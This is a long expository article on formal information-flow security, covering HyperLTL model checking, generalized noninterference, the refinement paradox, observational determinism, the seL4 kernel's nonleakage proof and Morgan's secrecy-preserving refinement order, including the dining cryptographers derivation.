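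Correnson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a program that counts votes for two candidates, A and B. After each vote it outputs both counts. The program should treat the candidates alike, so for every run there should be another in which the two counts are exchanged throughout. In a faulty version, a vote for B sets B's count to A's count plus one. Consider a run that starts with two votes for A, which give A two votes and B none. Its partner would have to reach zero for A and two for B. But the other candidates for a partner fail as follows:

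| First two votes | Count for A | Count for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 2 |
| B, A | 1 | 1 |
| B, B | 0 | 1 |

Every run of the program starts in one of these four ways, so no partner exists and the program is faulty. This argument depends on having the program text, because someone who had only watched the program run could not rule out another run in which two votes for B give B a count of two.

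### What automatic checkers can decide

The memory and time needed to check a HyperLTL formula on a finite-state system depend on how often the formula's quantifiers alternate between "for all" and "there exists". According to Finkbeiner's survey, checking OD needs only nondeterministic logarithmic space in the size of the system, which is roughly enough memory for a few pointers to states. It can therefore be done in polynomial time. GNI has one alternation and needs polynomial space, and the known algorithms can take exponential time. Each further alternation adds another exponential to these bounds.

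The basic algorithm translates the part of the formula after the quantifiers into an automaton that reads several traces at once, then eliminates the quantifiers one by one, starting with the innermost. To eliminate an existential quantifier, it restricts the corresponding trace to actual runs of the system and then deletes that trace from the automaton's input. A universal quantifier is equivalent to "there is no run for which the condition fails", so eliminating it requires the complement of an automaton, which accepts exactly what the original rejects. The complement can be exponentially larger, and this is where the heavy computation arises. For OD, the algorithm only needs to track the current pair of states in two runs. For GNI, the complement has to track every state that a suitable π″ could currently be in. A system with 20 states has 400 pairs of states but more than a million sets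 of states.

Because of these constructions, the basic algorithm is hard to implement efficiently, and practical tools use other methods. MCHyper checks hardware circuits against formulas without quantifier alternation. It combines k copies of the circuit with a monitor that detects violations, and an ordinary model checker can then check the result.

For policies such as GNI, one method treats the quantifiers as players in a game. The universal player extends π and π′ step by step, and the existential player must extend π″ to match. If the existential player has a winning strategy, the system satisfies the formula. The converse fails because the existential player must move without knowing how π and π′ will continue. Suppose the assistant privately settles on a slot at once when h = 1, but only at the last moment when h = 0. Both slots remain possible for both secrets, so GNI holds. But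 if π′ has h = 0 and π″ must have h = 1, the existential player must commit to a slot before π′ shows which one is needed. Prophecy variables fix this by giving the existential player information about the universal player's future moves. With them, the method can verify every formula of this kind that holds for a finite-state system.

Finkbeiner lists two other approaches. Bounded model checking examines runs only up to a fixed length, so it can leave a question open. Language inclusion is complete. The checker builds an automaton for all traces that have a suitable partner in the system, then tests whether it accepts every run of the system, which avoids an explicit complement. Finkbeiner also reports that no general algorithm can decide whether some set of traces satisfies a given "for all, there exists" formula, or whether some implementation can satisfy a given HyperLTL formula, even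 one with only universal quantifiers.

Software usually has infinitely many possible runs, for instance because its inputs can be arbitrary integers. Bug-finding tools normally explore a sample of these runs, but a sample is not enough for a policy with an existential quantifier, since the missing partner may be among the runs the tool skipped. Correnson and colleagues therefore use two engines for symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many inputs. One engine looks for a run that might lack a partner, and the other encodes the claim that no partner exists. Their prototype found violations in its test programs within seconds and without human help. The prototype handles conditions that must hold at every point of comparison, so finite initial parts of the runs are enough to expose a violation.

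Proofs by hand or with a proof assistant can go further. Dardinier and Müller consider a program that picks an arbitrary integer y and sets l := h + y. The program violates ordinary noninterference because l varies, but it satisfies GNI because every value of l is possible for every h. Disproving GNI for another program requires showing that there are two runs, A and B, such that no run with A's high input has B's low output. Their logic was the first of its type that could prove statements of this form. It can prove or disprove any hyperproperty of a program's initial and final states, but it covers only terminating runs.

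## The refinement paradox

A proof that a program satisfies generalized noninterference (GNI) holds only for the program's exact set of traces. If a programmer removes some of these traces, the resulting program may leak secrets, even though it can do nothing that the original could not.

### Secure programs with leaky refinements

Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, and may choose freely among the three. If a trace records just the secret and the output, the system has four traces:

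| Secret bit h | Output | Choices that lead to it | Still possible if the system always outputs h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "0" or "h" | yes |
| 0 | 1 | "1" | no |
| 1 | 0 | "0" | no |
| 1 | 1 | "1" or "h" | yes |

The table contains all four combinations of secret and output, so the system satisfies GNI. Suppose a programmer settles the choice by always outputting h. Two traces remain, both from the original system. GNI requires a run with h = 0 and output 1, but no such run remains. Anyone who knows the program can read the secret from the output.

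Deleting the option of outputting h from the original system would not help. A system that chooses only between 0 and 1 has the same four traces, so "always output h" refines that system too. The scheduling assistant is the same example with slots A and B as the outputs. Eight of its refinements remove traces but keep both values of h possible, and only the two that always offer the same slot still satisfy GNI.

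Dardinier and Müller's program that picks an arbitrary integer y and publishes h + y also satisfies GNI, but it behaves differently under refinement. If a programmer fixes y = 0, the program publishes h itself. The secrets 3 and 5 then produce the outputs 3 and 5, and no run combines the secret 3 with the output 5. Any other constant also reveals h, since an observer can subtract it. Weaker restrictions on y reveal less. Dardinier and Müller limit y to at most 9, so an observer who sees the output 20 learns that h is at least 11. If y must be even, the output shows whether h is odd or even.

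Fixing the slot without reference to h is safe in the assistant, but fixing y without reference to h in this program reveals the whole secret. Setting y = −h makes every output 0 and reveals nothing. A rule such as "never let a choice depend on the secret" therefore does not separate safe refinements from unsafe ones.

A harmful refinement can also look like an ordinary design decision. Mantel describes a system with two public events and one secret event, each of which can happen at most once, in any order. The designer decides that one of the public events must wait until the other public event or the secret event has happened. An outsider who sees the delayed event without first seeing the other public event can infer that the secret event has happened.

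### Which policies survive refinement

Refinement in the basic sense replaces a system T with a subset of T. Every refinement therefore preserves a hyperproperty H exactly when every subset of every system in H is also in H, that is, when H is subset-closed.

Clarkson and Schneider reach this result by asking when satisfying a policy and refining it amount to the same thing. For a trace property P they always do, since both mean T ⊆ P. For hyperproperties, they represent the system T by its lift [T], the collection of all its subsets, and ask for which H the following holds for every T:

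T ∈ H exactly when [T] ⊆ H.

If [T] ⊆ H, then T ∈ H, because T is a subset of itself. The converse requires that whenever T is in H, every subset of T is too. The equivalence therefore holds exactly when H is subset-closed.

Lifts of trace properties are subset-closed, and so is observational determinism (OD). GNI is not, because a system with the traces t₁, t₂ and t₃ may satisfy it but violate it once t₃ is removed. The paradox also arises outside secrecy, since the limit on the mean response time over all runs is not subset-closed either. Removing the fast runs raises the mean.

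Every hypersafety property is subset-closed. To prove this, suppose H is hypersafety and contains T but not some subset T′ of T. By the definition of hypersafety, there is an observation M of T′ that no system in H extends. Each trace in M is the beginning of a trace in T′, which is also in T. So T also extends M and is therefore outside H, which contradicts the assumption.

Not every subset-closed hyperproperty is hypersafety. The requirement that every request eventually get an offer is subset-closed because it concerns each run separately, but it is a liveness property, so no finite observation can refute it. Termination-sensitive noninterference is also subset-closed but not hypersafety.

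### A test on the formula

When a policy is written in HyperLTL, its quantifiers often show whether it survives refinement. Take a formula of the form

∀π₁ … ∀πₖ. φ,

where φ contains no further trace quantifiers. The system T satisfies it if φ holds for every choice of k runs from T. Whether φ holds depends only on the k runs and not on what else the system can do. Any k runs of a refinement T′ are also runs of T, so φ holds for them too, and T′ satisfies the formula.

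The argument fails when the formula contains an existential quantifier, because the run it requires may be in T but not in T′. In GNI, this is the third run, π″. Requiring that a simulated coin be able to show both heads and tails takes two existential quantifiers, one for each result, and an implementation that shows only heads lacks the required run that shows tails.

A formula that fails the test may still survive refinement. For example,

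∀π ∃π′. G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

requires every run to have a partner with the same outputs. Every system satisfies it, because each run can be its own partner.

Refinement also preserves some policies that no formula with only universal quantifiers can express. One is SecS, which forbids a system from outputting all the shares of a split secret, even in different runs. SecS is hypersafety and therefore subset-closed. Suppose that a formula with n universal quantifiers followed by a quantifier-free condition φ expressed it. Consider a system that outputs all n + 1 shares of a secret, each in a different run. Any n of these runs satisfy SecS on their own, so φ would hold for every choice of n runs. The whole system would then satisfy the formula, although it violates SecS.

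### Who noticed it first

The problem hardly arises for noninterference as Goguen and Meseguer defined it in 1982. Their machines are deterministic, with one run for each sequence of commands, so removing a run would mean refusing some commands. McCullough's version for nondeterministic systems dates from 1987. According to Mantel, the usual reference for the conflict between security and refinement is Jeremy Jacob's 1989 paper *On the Derivation of Secure Components*.

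One of the two difficulties Jacob identified is that making a system more specific can make it either less or more secure. Both happen with the scheduling assistant. The original satisfies GNI, its refinement {0A, 0B, 1A} violates it, and the further refinement {0A, 1A} satisfies it again.

Developers also can't deal with different observers one at a time. Suppose the assistant makes offers to two outsiders. When h = 0, it offers either A to both or B to both. When h = 1, it offers A to the first and either A or B to the second. If the first outsider is offered B, they can infer that h = 0, while the second learns nothing from either offer. Removing the run in which both get B protects the first outsider, but then the second can infer from an offer of B that h = 1.

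Jacob's own method was to refine a specification until it was ready to implement and then remove traces for one observer after another until all the requirements held. In the example, this takes one more step and leaves an assistant that offers everyone A. Mantel objects that, in general, the process may never end and the result may no longer be useful.

Graham-Cumming and Sanders introduced *On the refinement of non-interference* (1991) by remarking that functional refinement was already known not to preserve security. Mantel reports that in 1992 O'Halloran described the designer's task as staying between two bounds. The functional requirements set an upper bound on what the system may do, and the confidentiality requirements set a lower bound, because an outsider stays uncertain only if enough different runs remain possible. McLean's interleaving policies of 1994 also set a lower bound,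 since they require further runs to be possible.

In the same year Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, in *Non-interference through Determinism*, presented security properties that refinement does preserve. The word "paradoxical" was in use for the older properties by 1995. Of these authors, Jacob has the earliest claim to the observation, and the papers of 1994 and 1995 analyse or avoid a problem that specialists already knew. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still calls the refinement of secure information flow an "old difficult task".

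### Leaks through hidden data

In practice, programmers refining a specification not only remove traces but also choose how to represent data. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, imagine a malicious developer who wants to plant a leak and still deliver a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification. Most of their examples use the B method, a form of stepwise refinement in which developers prove at each step that no user can make the new version do anything the old one rules out. The new version may have internal variables that the old one lacked.

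The simplest example is a specification with a single operation, which returns either true or false. The developer adds a hidden variable that stores a private key. Each call returns true if the stored number is even and false if it is odd, then halves the number and discards any remainder. If the key is 13, the first four calls return false, true, false, false. Reading false as 1 and true as 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 1, the binary digits of 13 from lowest to highest. Recovering a 256-bit key takes 256 calls. The specification does not mention the key, so nobody could have stated or proved a secrecy policy for it at that level.

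Another example is a login manager with an operation that lists the user accounts in any order. In the developer's version, the list is in ascending order if the administrator's password is smaller than a guess that the developer controls, and in descending order otherwise. Every list is correct, but if there are at least two accounts, each call reveals whether the password is smaller than the guess. With well-chosen guesses, twenty calls are enough to find the password among a million possibilities.

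Requiring ascending order would remove this channel, but Jaeger and Hardin consider this an impractical and indirect way to ensure confidentiality. The specification can also require the list to depend only on the set of accounts. Even then, the developer can make the operation take longer when the password is above the guess, or put an encoded copy of the password in the output variable and overwrite it before the operation ends. Both versions are valid refinements in B.

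Refinement preserves a trace property, even a safety property, only if the traces record the moments at which a violation could occur. Jaeger and Hardin specify an airlock whose two doors must never be open together. B requires this condition to hold only between operations, so a valid refinement of the operation that opens the first door may also open the second, wait, and lock it again before finishing.

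The developer can also exploit gaps in a specification. If a specification requires a function to return the first element of a list but doesn't define the result for an empty list, the developer can make the function return a secret in that case.

Coq, a proof assistant, has no built-in notion of refinement, but Jaeger and Hardin find the same problem there. They specify the two truth values abstractly, together with an unspecified function from truth values to truth values. The developer represents false by even natural numbers and true by odd ones. The numbers can carry extra information, and the function can use it. For example, it can return false for 0 and true for 2, although both stand for false. The specification permits this because it doesn't require the function to give equal results for equal arguments.

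### A correct stack that leaks

A leak can also arise without a malicious programmer, if the scheduler's decisions depend on the secret. Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, consider a program whose three threads share a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. The first thread pushes 0 and then pops an item into the public variable low1. The second pushes 1 and then pops an item into low2. When both pushes have finished, the third thread pushes 2 and then reads a secret bit.

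Suppose first that the stack is atomic, meaning each operation takes effect in a single step. Then no scheduler can ensure that low1 equals the secret. A pop that happens before the third thread reads the secret cannot depend on it. A later pop can return only 2 or whichever of 0 and 1 was pushed last, because the other number lies too deep for the program's two pops to reach. The order of 0 and 1 is already fixed by then, so the scheduler can no longer choose between them.

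Real implementations are more complicated. Attiya and Enea take one that keeps the items in an array. A pop first looks up where the used part of the array ends, and then searches backwards from there for an item to take. This gives the scheduler the following opportunity:

1. It lets the first thread push 0 and then the second push 1.
2. It starts both pops and suspends them just after they have looked up the end of the array.
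3. It lets the third thread push 2, which lands beyond the part that the suspended pops will search, and read the secret.
4. If the secret is 1, it resumes the first thread, whose pop takes the 1. If the secret is 0, it resumes the second thread, whose pop takes the 1 and leaves the 0 for the first.

In both cases low1 equals the secret. Each run is legitimate by itself, because an atomic stack would give the same results if both pops came before the push of 2. But with an atomic stack the scheduler would have to decide the order of the pops before the secret was known, while the array lets it do so afterwards. The implementation is a correct refinement by the usual standard for concurrent data structures, which compares the results of single runs.

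The attack requires a scheduler that has access to the secret, and Clarkson and Schneider's condition on schedulers rules out such a scheduler. The atomic stack, however, prevents a scheduler from copying the secret into low1 even when the condition does not hold.

### Whether it is a paradox

The apparent contradiction is that the specification seems secure and refinement seems to preserve what matters about it, yet the refined system leaks.

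McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, say that the phenomenon is "of course not a paradox" and shows only that refinement is relative to the properties one wants to preserve. Ordinary refinement does not preserve speed either. Jaeger and Hardin also think that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement concerns what results a program gives, whereas confidentiality restricts how the program arrives at them. They add that refinement preserves the properties that a specification describes, but that there is no reason to expect it to preserve properties of the specification itself. For example, a specification that leaves nothing open may lose this quality when a developer replaces a set with an ordered list.

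Roscoe rejects the claim that the specification was secure. McIver and Morgan quote him as saying it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure when it is allowed to behave as though it were insecure. They propose a measure that leads to the same conclusion, the maximum number of bits about the secret that can leak over all ways of resolving the open choices. By this measure, a program that sets a public variable to any of its possible values is insecure, even though its text does not mention the secret. The original scheduling assistant, with one secret bit and two slots, can leak the whole secret.

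Which side is right depends on what the open choice stands for. If the designer has not decided yet, the specification stands for all the programs that someone might build from it, and Roscoe's objection is hard to answer. Calling the assistant's specification secure is misleading when most ways to complete it leak. If instead the choice will stay open in the finished system, and nothing connected with the secret resolves it, then it is true and useful to say that the system satisfies GNI, because every offer remains compatible with both values of h. The stack shows that finishing the program does not guarantee this, since a scheduler can still resolve choices while the program runs.

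The comparison with speed also understates the practical problem. A user with a clock will notice that an implementation has become slow, but a loss of secrecy may go unnoticed, because the specification allows each of the implementation's runs and black-box testing cannot prove a violation of GNI. Roscoe's standard avoids this danger, but it rules out the assistant's specification merely for leaving the slot open. The designer therefore has to restrict that choice before claiming any security, most simply by making everything a low observer sees deterministic.

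## Security policies that hold for every refinement

One way to avoid the refinement paradox is to strengthen the security policy until no refinement can violate it. Observational determinism (OD) is strong enough because it still holds when refinement removes traces from a system. However, OD also forbids any nondeterminism that low observers can see, even if it has nothing to do with a secret.

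### Noninterference through determinism

Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf (1996) wanted developers to refine secure systems with the same methods as other systems. The usual practice was to write a security model separately from the functional requirements and then show that the two corresponded. They instead expressed secrecy in a process algebra, a notation that describes a system by the events it can take part in. CSP, the best-known process algebra, also records which events a system may refuse.

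One approach treats the high users as a source of nondeterminism. The designer hides the high events, so anything the high users do appears as a nondeterministic choice inside the system. If the remaining low view is deterministic, the high users do not affect it. In CSP, a system is deterministic if, after the same sequence of events, it never accepts an event in one run and refuses it in another.

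In the scheduling assistant, hiding the secret bit h turns the leaky program {0A, 1B} into a system that offers A or B nondeterministically. The original assistant has the same low view, so the test rejects both programs. It accepts {0A, 1A}, which always offers A.

Refinement preserves this kind of security. In CSP, a refinement may neither do nor refuse anything that the original could not. A deterministic system therefore has no refinement except itself, because removing an event would mean refusing something the system always accepted. If P′ refines P, the low view of P′ refines the low view of P, and if the low view of P is deterministic, the two views are identical. Roscoe and colleagues point out that efficient algorithms can check their security properties automatically.

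### Threads and races

Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, consider a program with three threads that run in parallel:

l := true | l := false | l := h

Here l is low and h is high. The last assignment to run determines the final value of l, so both values are possible whatever h is. If a low observer sees only the final value, the program satisfies generalized noninterference (GNI). But if each assignment is equally likely to run last, l ends up equal to h two times out of three. A scheduler that usually runs the third thread last leaks h almost every time. Zdancewic and Myers call this a refinement attack.

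Removing the third thread does not make the program safe. The code for l := false might share a cache line (a block of memory that the processor loads as a unit) with data that another program uses only when some secret is true. The secret can then affect which assignment comes last.

Zdancewic and Myers therefore adopt OD, which they credit to McLean and Roscoe, and combine it with a ban on races. A program has a race if nothing fixes the order of two accesses to the same memory location and at least one of them is a write. The three threads above race to write l. Two threads that write to different variables do not race, even though either write may come first. Zdancewic and Myers accept such a program because they compare runs one memory location at a time. Another thread could detect the order of the two writes only through a race, which they forbid. The scheduler can therefore still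 choose which write comes first, and its choice can depend on the machine's workload.

Zdancewic and Myers treat timing in a similar way. Suppose one thread sets l to false either at once or after a delay, depending on h, while a second thread waits and then copies l into another low variable. The copy reveals h, and the ban on races excludes the program. If a single thread delays when h is true and then sets l to false, only an observer with a clock outside the system can measure the difference. Zdancewic and Myers accept this program. They argue that leaks between programs on one machine can usually carry more information than such external timing leaks, and are easier to control because each program can be checked before it runs.

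### Why the low output must be unique

No policy weaker than OD is enough to guarantee GNI under every refinement, as the following argument shows. Suppose a system receives a secret s and a low input x, and then produces a low output. Assume that at least two secrets are possible and that every secret can occur with every low input. Let O(s, x) be the set of low outputs possible for s and x.

If the system satisfies GNI, any output that is possible with one secret is possible with all of them, so O(s, x) is the same set for every s. Call it O(x). Suppose that O(x) contains two different outputs, a and b. Choose a secret s₁ and refine the system so that, on input x, it outputs

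- a if the secret is s₁,
- b if the secret is anything else.

This refinement only removes traces, and it still accepts every input. But an outsider who enters x now learns whether the secret is s₁. GNI fails because no run combines s₁ with the output b.

If O(x) contains only one output for each x, a refinement that accepts all inputs must produce that output for every s. The low behaviour therefore stays the same, and GNI still holds. So GNI holds for every refinement that accepts all inputs exactly when each low input has a unique low output, which is what OD requires for systems of this form.

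The condition about inputs matters even for deterministic systems. Suppose the outsider asks for slot A or slot B and the assistant always grants the request. Two of the four possible runs are the one with h = 0 and a request for A and the one with h = 1 and a request for B. The subset containing only these two runs violates GNI, because the request reveals h. But no programmer could produce this subset, since h and the request are both inputs.

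The policy holds for every refinement only if the low input alone determines the offer. In the original example, the rule "always offer the earlier slot" meets this condition because it allows only one offer, and that offer depends on the times of the free slots, which are not secret. The secret is the reason for the busy slot. The rule "offer either" allows two offers, and the construction above refines it to {0A, 1B}, which leaks the secret. If it were secret whether slot A is free, a rule to offer the earliest free slot would also leak, because an offer of B would show that A is taken.

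The argument also assumes that whoever resolves the open choice can make it depend on the secret. Most attempts to relax OD start from this assumption.

### What the requirement rules out

In *A new algorithm for low-deterministic security*, Giffhorn and Snelting (2014) write that observational determinism (OD) "never gained popularity" because its simple form prohibits all low nondeterminism, even when the nondeterminism is secure. An assistant that chose randomly between A and B would fail OD for this reason.

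Encryption is a harder case. Suppose a program encrypts a secret bit m by picking a random key bit k and publishing 0 if m and k are equal and 1 if they differ. An outsider who doesn't know k learns nothing about m, since both published values are equally likely for either message. But the program violates OD because the published bit varies. To satisfy OD, it would have to publish the same bit every time, and then the intended recipient would learn nothing either. The paradox is still a danger here, as it was for the program that publishes h + y, because the security depends on how probable each key is, and a programmer who always picks k = 0 publishes m itself.

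Clarkson and colleagues make a similar point about the earlier program that outputs 0, 1 or h. They think the program might be acceptable if the choice is made so that both outputs are equally likely, but an adversary who can influence the choice could exploit it. They conclude that the right policy depends on the adversary's power.

In *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP*, Roscoe and Huang (2013) later called determinism of the low view "not a workable definition" in Timed CSP, which extends CSP with time. Many Timed CSP processes have no deterministic refinement, so a developer can't satisfy the definition simply by settling the remaining choices.

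One reply is to allow visible variation as long as secrets cannot influence it. Giffhorn and Snelting relax OD in this way. When the order of two conflicting low events is not fixed, they reject the program only if high events may influence that order. This requires a proof that no such influence exists, and the influence can be hard to spot. In one of their examples, the first thread sets x to 0 and prints x. The second thread reads a secret PIN, counts it down to zero and then sets x to 1. The program never copies the PIN into x, and it can print 0 or 1 whatever the PIN is. But a larger PIN delays the second thread's assignment to x. If the scheduler picks each thread with equal probability after every statement, the program prints 0 with probability 44/64 when the PIN is 0 and 57/64 when it is 1.

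Giffhorn and Snelting's tool, JOANA, looks for such influences in a graph of the program whose edges show which statements can affect which others. It also works out which statements may run in parallel. The programmer only has to label inputs and outputs as high or low. The tool can handle Java programs of about 50,000 lines. Its attacker is stronger than Zdancewic and Myers's in one respect, because he can see the order of writes to different variables. But he cannot tell whether a program is stuck in an infinite loop, so the tool permits leaks through nontermination.

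The relaxed criterion gives up some of the protection against refinement. As the argument about O(x) shows, any visible choice that remains open can reveal a secret if whoever resolves it knows the secret. A scheduler that could read the PIN could use even a harmless race to signal it. Anyone who relies on the relaxed criterion must therefore also show that the scheduler has no access to secrets. Strict OD needs no such assumption because it holds for every scheduler, which is why Giffhorn and Snelting started from it.

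### The seL4 kernel

Requiring the low view to be strictly deterministic has proved practical for at least one operating-system kernel. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the 8,830 lines of C in the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. The proof covers a configuration that divides the system into partitions and specifies which of them may send information to which others, and the proof treats all software in the partitions as malicious.

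An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the C code refines an abstract specification of the kernel. If refinement preserves a security policy, then proving the policy for the specification also proves it for the C code. Murray and colleagues estimate that this reduced the effort by about a factor of ten.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had developed a suitable policy, which they call nonleakage, in an earlier paper, *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*. It applies to any partition p and any two reachable states that agree on the scheduler's data, on the contents of p, and on the contents of every partition from which information may reach p in the next n steps. The contents of p must then be the same after n steps from each state, whichever steps the system takes. Nonleakage does not require a matching run to exist, so it survives refinement.

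Nonleakage also excludes visible nondeterminism. When the two states it compares are the same state, the policy requires every possible next state to look the same to p. Murray and colleagues give the same reason as for O(x), which is that an open choice that a partition can see might stand for a confidential source of information in some refinement.

The original specification did not meet this requirement. In several places, the C code made visible choices using data in the kernel's memory that the specification did not describe, so the specification left the results open. By the time of the earlier paper, the team had proved confidentiality for 98 per cent of the specification's functions in less than 15 person-months. The rest were nondeterministic functions that hid possible sources of confidential information. The team had to describe these functions in more detail and repair the proof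 that the C code refines the specification. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, compared with 26 for the security proofs. Some choices, such as how the kernel assigns certain internal identifiers to address spaces, could stay open because no partition can see their results.

The extra work prevents the attack in which Jaeger and Hardin's malicious developer leaked a key. A proof of nonleakage would already fail for their specification, because the specification leaves open a choice between true and false that the caller can see.

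seL4's original scheduler did not isolate partitions from each other, so the team added one that runs the partitions in a fixed rotation, each for a fixed length of time. Within a partition, the choice of thread depends only on that partition's state. Since every partition may know the rotation, nonleakage protects only a partition's contents, not how many steps it has taken.

Nobody can make the arrival of interrupts, the hardware signals that need the kernel's attention, deterministic in the same way. The model instead reads them from an infinite stream, and the proof covers every possible stream. The two runs being compared have their timer interrupts at the same points in the stream. This makes the uncertainty a public input, so the system no longer has an open choice to resolve. The approach requires a configuration that switches off all interrupts except the timer's, so programs that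 use other devices must keep checking whether those devices need attention.

The proof also exposed a channel that the team had not explicitly considered. Programs refer to kernel objects through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that carry access rights. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that gives up its capability could find out whether another partition still has one. For every capability that crosses a partition boundary, the solution was to place a spare copy where no partition can reach it. The last copy then never disappears, but the communication channels between partitions become permanent.

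The C code stayed the same apart from the new scheduler and one small change to simplify verification. Murray and colleagues assume that the hardware behaves as modelled and that the configuration, compiler, boot code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct. Devices must also not access memory without going through the processor. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the meaning of the C code, which addresses the assumption about the compiler.

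Leaks through details that the model omits remain possible. If someone adapted seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching partitions, one partition could leave data there for the next. The proof might still succeed, because the model would not include those registers.

The model also largely omits timing. A partition can delay the next one by making a system call just before its turn ends, and partitions can affect each other's speed through shared caches. Clearing the caches at every switch or refusing system calls near the end of a turn would reduce these leaks but would also slow the system. Murray and colleagues let whoever deploys the system decide whether to use these measures.

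## Notions of refinement that preserve secrecy

The seL4 team rewrote its specification until ordinary refinement could no longer break the security policy. The other remedy is to change what counts as a refinement. A designer can then keep generalized noninterference (GNI) as the policy and use specifications that leave visible choices open, but has to show that each development step leaks no secrets.

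### The shadow of a hidden variable

In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan considers programs with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. He adds a third component to the state, called the shadow of h, which is the set H of values that h could still have given everything an observer has seen. Each statement updates the shadow along with the variables.

| Statement | Effect on the shadow H |
|---|---|
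| Set v to an expression E | Keep only the values of h for which E equals the v now seen |
| Choose v from a set E | Keep only the values of h for which E contains the v now seen |
| Set h to an expression E | Replace each value in H with the value E takes for it |
| Choose h from a set E | Replace H with all the values that the choice could have produced |

If H is {0, 1, 2, 3} and the program sets v to the remainder of h divided by 2, an observer who sees v = 1 is left with H = {1, 3}. If the program then chooses h again from {0, 1, 2, 3}, the shadow H again contains all four values.

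An implementation I refines a specification S in Morgan's sense when, from every starting state,

for each outcome (v, h, H₁) of I there is an outcome (v, h, H₀) of S with H₀ ⊆ H₁.

This is ordinary refinement with an added condition on the shadows, which requires each outcome of the implementation to leave the observer at least as uncertain as some outcome of the specification with the same v and h would. A specification may therefore shrink the shadow as it runs, but a refinement may not shrink it further.

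Take the specification "choose v from {0, 1}" and the proposed refinement "set v to h". The observer does not know h at the start, so H is {0, 1}.

| State before (v, h, H) | After "choose v from {0, 1}" | After "set v to h" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, {0, 1}) | (0, 0, {0, 1}) or (1, 0, {0, 1}) | (0, 0, {0}) |
| (0, 1, {0, 1}) | (0, 1, {0, 1}) or (1, 1, {0, 1}) | (1, 1, {1}) |

Ordinary refinement accepts this step because the values of v and h in the last column also occur in the middle one. Morgan's order rejects it because {0} does not contain {0, 1}. "Set v to 0" is a valid refinement, since it leaves the shadow at {0, 1}. "Set v to h" would also be valid if the observer had known h from the start, because the shadow would then have started with only one value.

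If the scheduling assistant makes its offer in a single step, it is the same program with slots in place of numbers. Of the eight refinements that remove traces but keep both values of h possible, Morgan's order, like GNI, accepts only the two that always offer the same slot. It rejects, for example, the refinement that offers only A when h = 0 and either slot when h = 1, because an offer of B then shrinks the shadow to {1}. Morgan's order still accepts the original assistant as a specification, whereas Roscoe and colleagues' test rejects it.

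Morgan shows that this agreement with noninterference holds in general. Suppose a program chooses v from a set that may depend on h. It refines "choose v from all possible values" exactly when the set is the same for every h. For other specifications, the order guarantees only that the implementation reveals no more than the specification does.

### What the attacker sees

*How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) models an attacker who has the source code and steps through the program in a debugger, one statement at a time. The debugger shows the current line and the value of v, but never the value of h, and the attacker remembers everything he sees. He cannot see what happens within a single statement. The statement "choose h from {0, 1}" therefore keeps h secret, while a program that executes either "set h to 0" or "set h to 1" reveals it, because he sees which line ran.

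Morgan arrived at this powerful attacker by requiring that familiar program transformations remain valid and asking what an attacker must then be able to see. One example is whether the program "set v to h; set v to 0" reveals h. Suppose v and h are bits, and we add the statement "choose v from {0, 1}" at the end.

1. The new statement overwrites v, so "set v to 0" has no effect on the result. The program equals "set v to h; choose v from {0, 1}".
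2. Leaving v unchanged is one way to carry out the choice. The program therefore has the refinement "set v to h".
3. This refinement reveals h. Since a refinement may not reveal more than its specification, the original program must have revealed h as well.

The attacker must therefore remember earlier values of v. By a similar argument, he must also be able to follow the program's flow, so a program that tests whether h = 0 reveals the answer even if it does nothing in either case.

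Refinement also has to work when the refined code is part of a larger program. Morgan's first definition compared the visible results and the shadows but ignored h, since the attacker cannot see it. By that definition, "choose h from {0, 1}" refines "set h to 0", because it leaves the attacker less certain. But if later code copies h into v, the refined program can output 1, which the original never did. After two more counterexamples of this kind, Morgan arrived at the comparison of whole triples. This definition is no stricter than necessary, because any step it rejects would also fail the first definition in some surrounding program.

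### Deriving the dining cryptographers protocol

An order that rejected every refinement would also preserve secrecy, so Morgan tests his order on a protocol devised by David Chaum. After dinner, a waiter tells three cryptographers that their bill has already been paid. They want to know whether one of them or the US National Security Agency paid, without learning which cryptographer paid if one of them did. Each pair flips a coin that the third cannot see. Each cryptographer then takes the two coins he can see and a bit that is 1 if he paid and 0 if he didn't, combines them using exclusive or (written ⊕), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and announces the result. The exclusive or of the three announcements is 1 exactly when a cryptographer paid.

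Let pᵢ be 1 if cryptographer i paid. The specification is the single statement

p := p₀ ⊕ p₁ ⊕ p₂,

which reveals whether one of them paid and hides who it was. Morgan takes the view of cryptographer 0, who sees p₀ and the coins c₁ and c₂, but not the coin c₀ that the other two share. The derivation runs as follows.

1. Before the specification, insert a block that flips c₀ and publishes s₁ = c₂ ⊕ p₁ ⊕ c₀. Morgan's Encryption Lemma permits this. It says that publishing an encrypted secret reveals nothing if, for every other value of the secret, some key would have produced the same message. Here the other value of c₀ would do.
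2. After the specification, publish s₀ = c₁ ⊕ p₀ ⊕ c₂ and s₂ = p ⊕ s₀ ⊕ s₁. Cryptographer 0 can already compute both, so they tell him nothing new.
3. Simplify s₂ to c₀ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ c₁. Cryptographer 2 can compute this without knowing p, so all three announcements can now come before p.
4. Replace p₀ ⊕ p₁ ⊕ p₂ with s₀ ⊕ s₁ ⊕ s₂. The two are equal because each coin occurs twice and cancels out.

The result is the protocol, and it needs no separate proof of secrecy. Morgan also considers a faulty version that adds and subtracts the coins instead, with s₁ = c₂ + p₁ − c₀. The coins still cancel, and ordinary refinement accepts this version. But s₁ can be 2, which reveals that cryptographer 1 paid, so no derivation in Morgan's order produces it.

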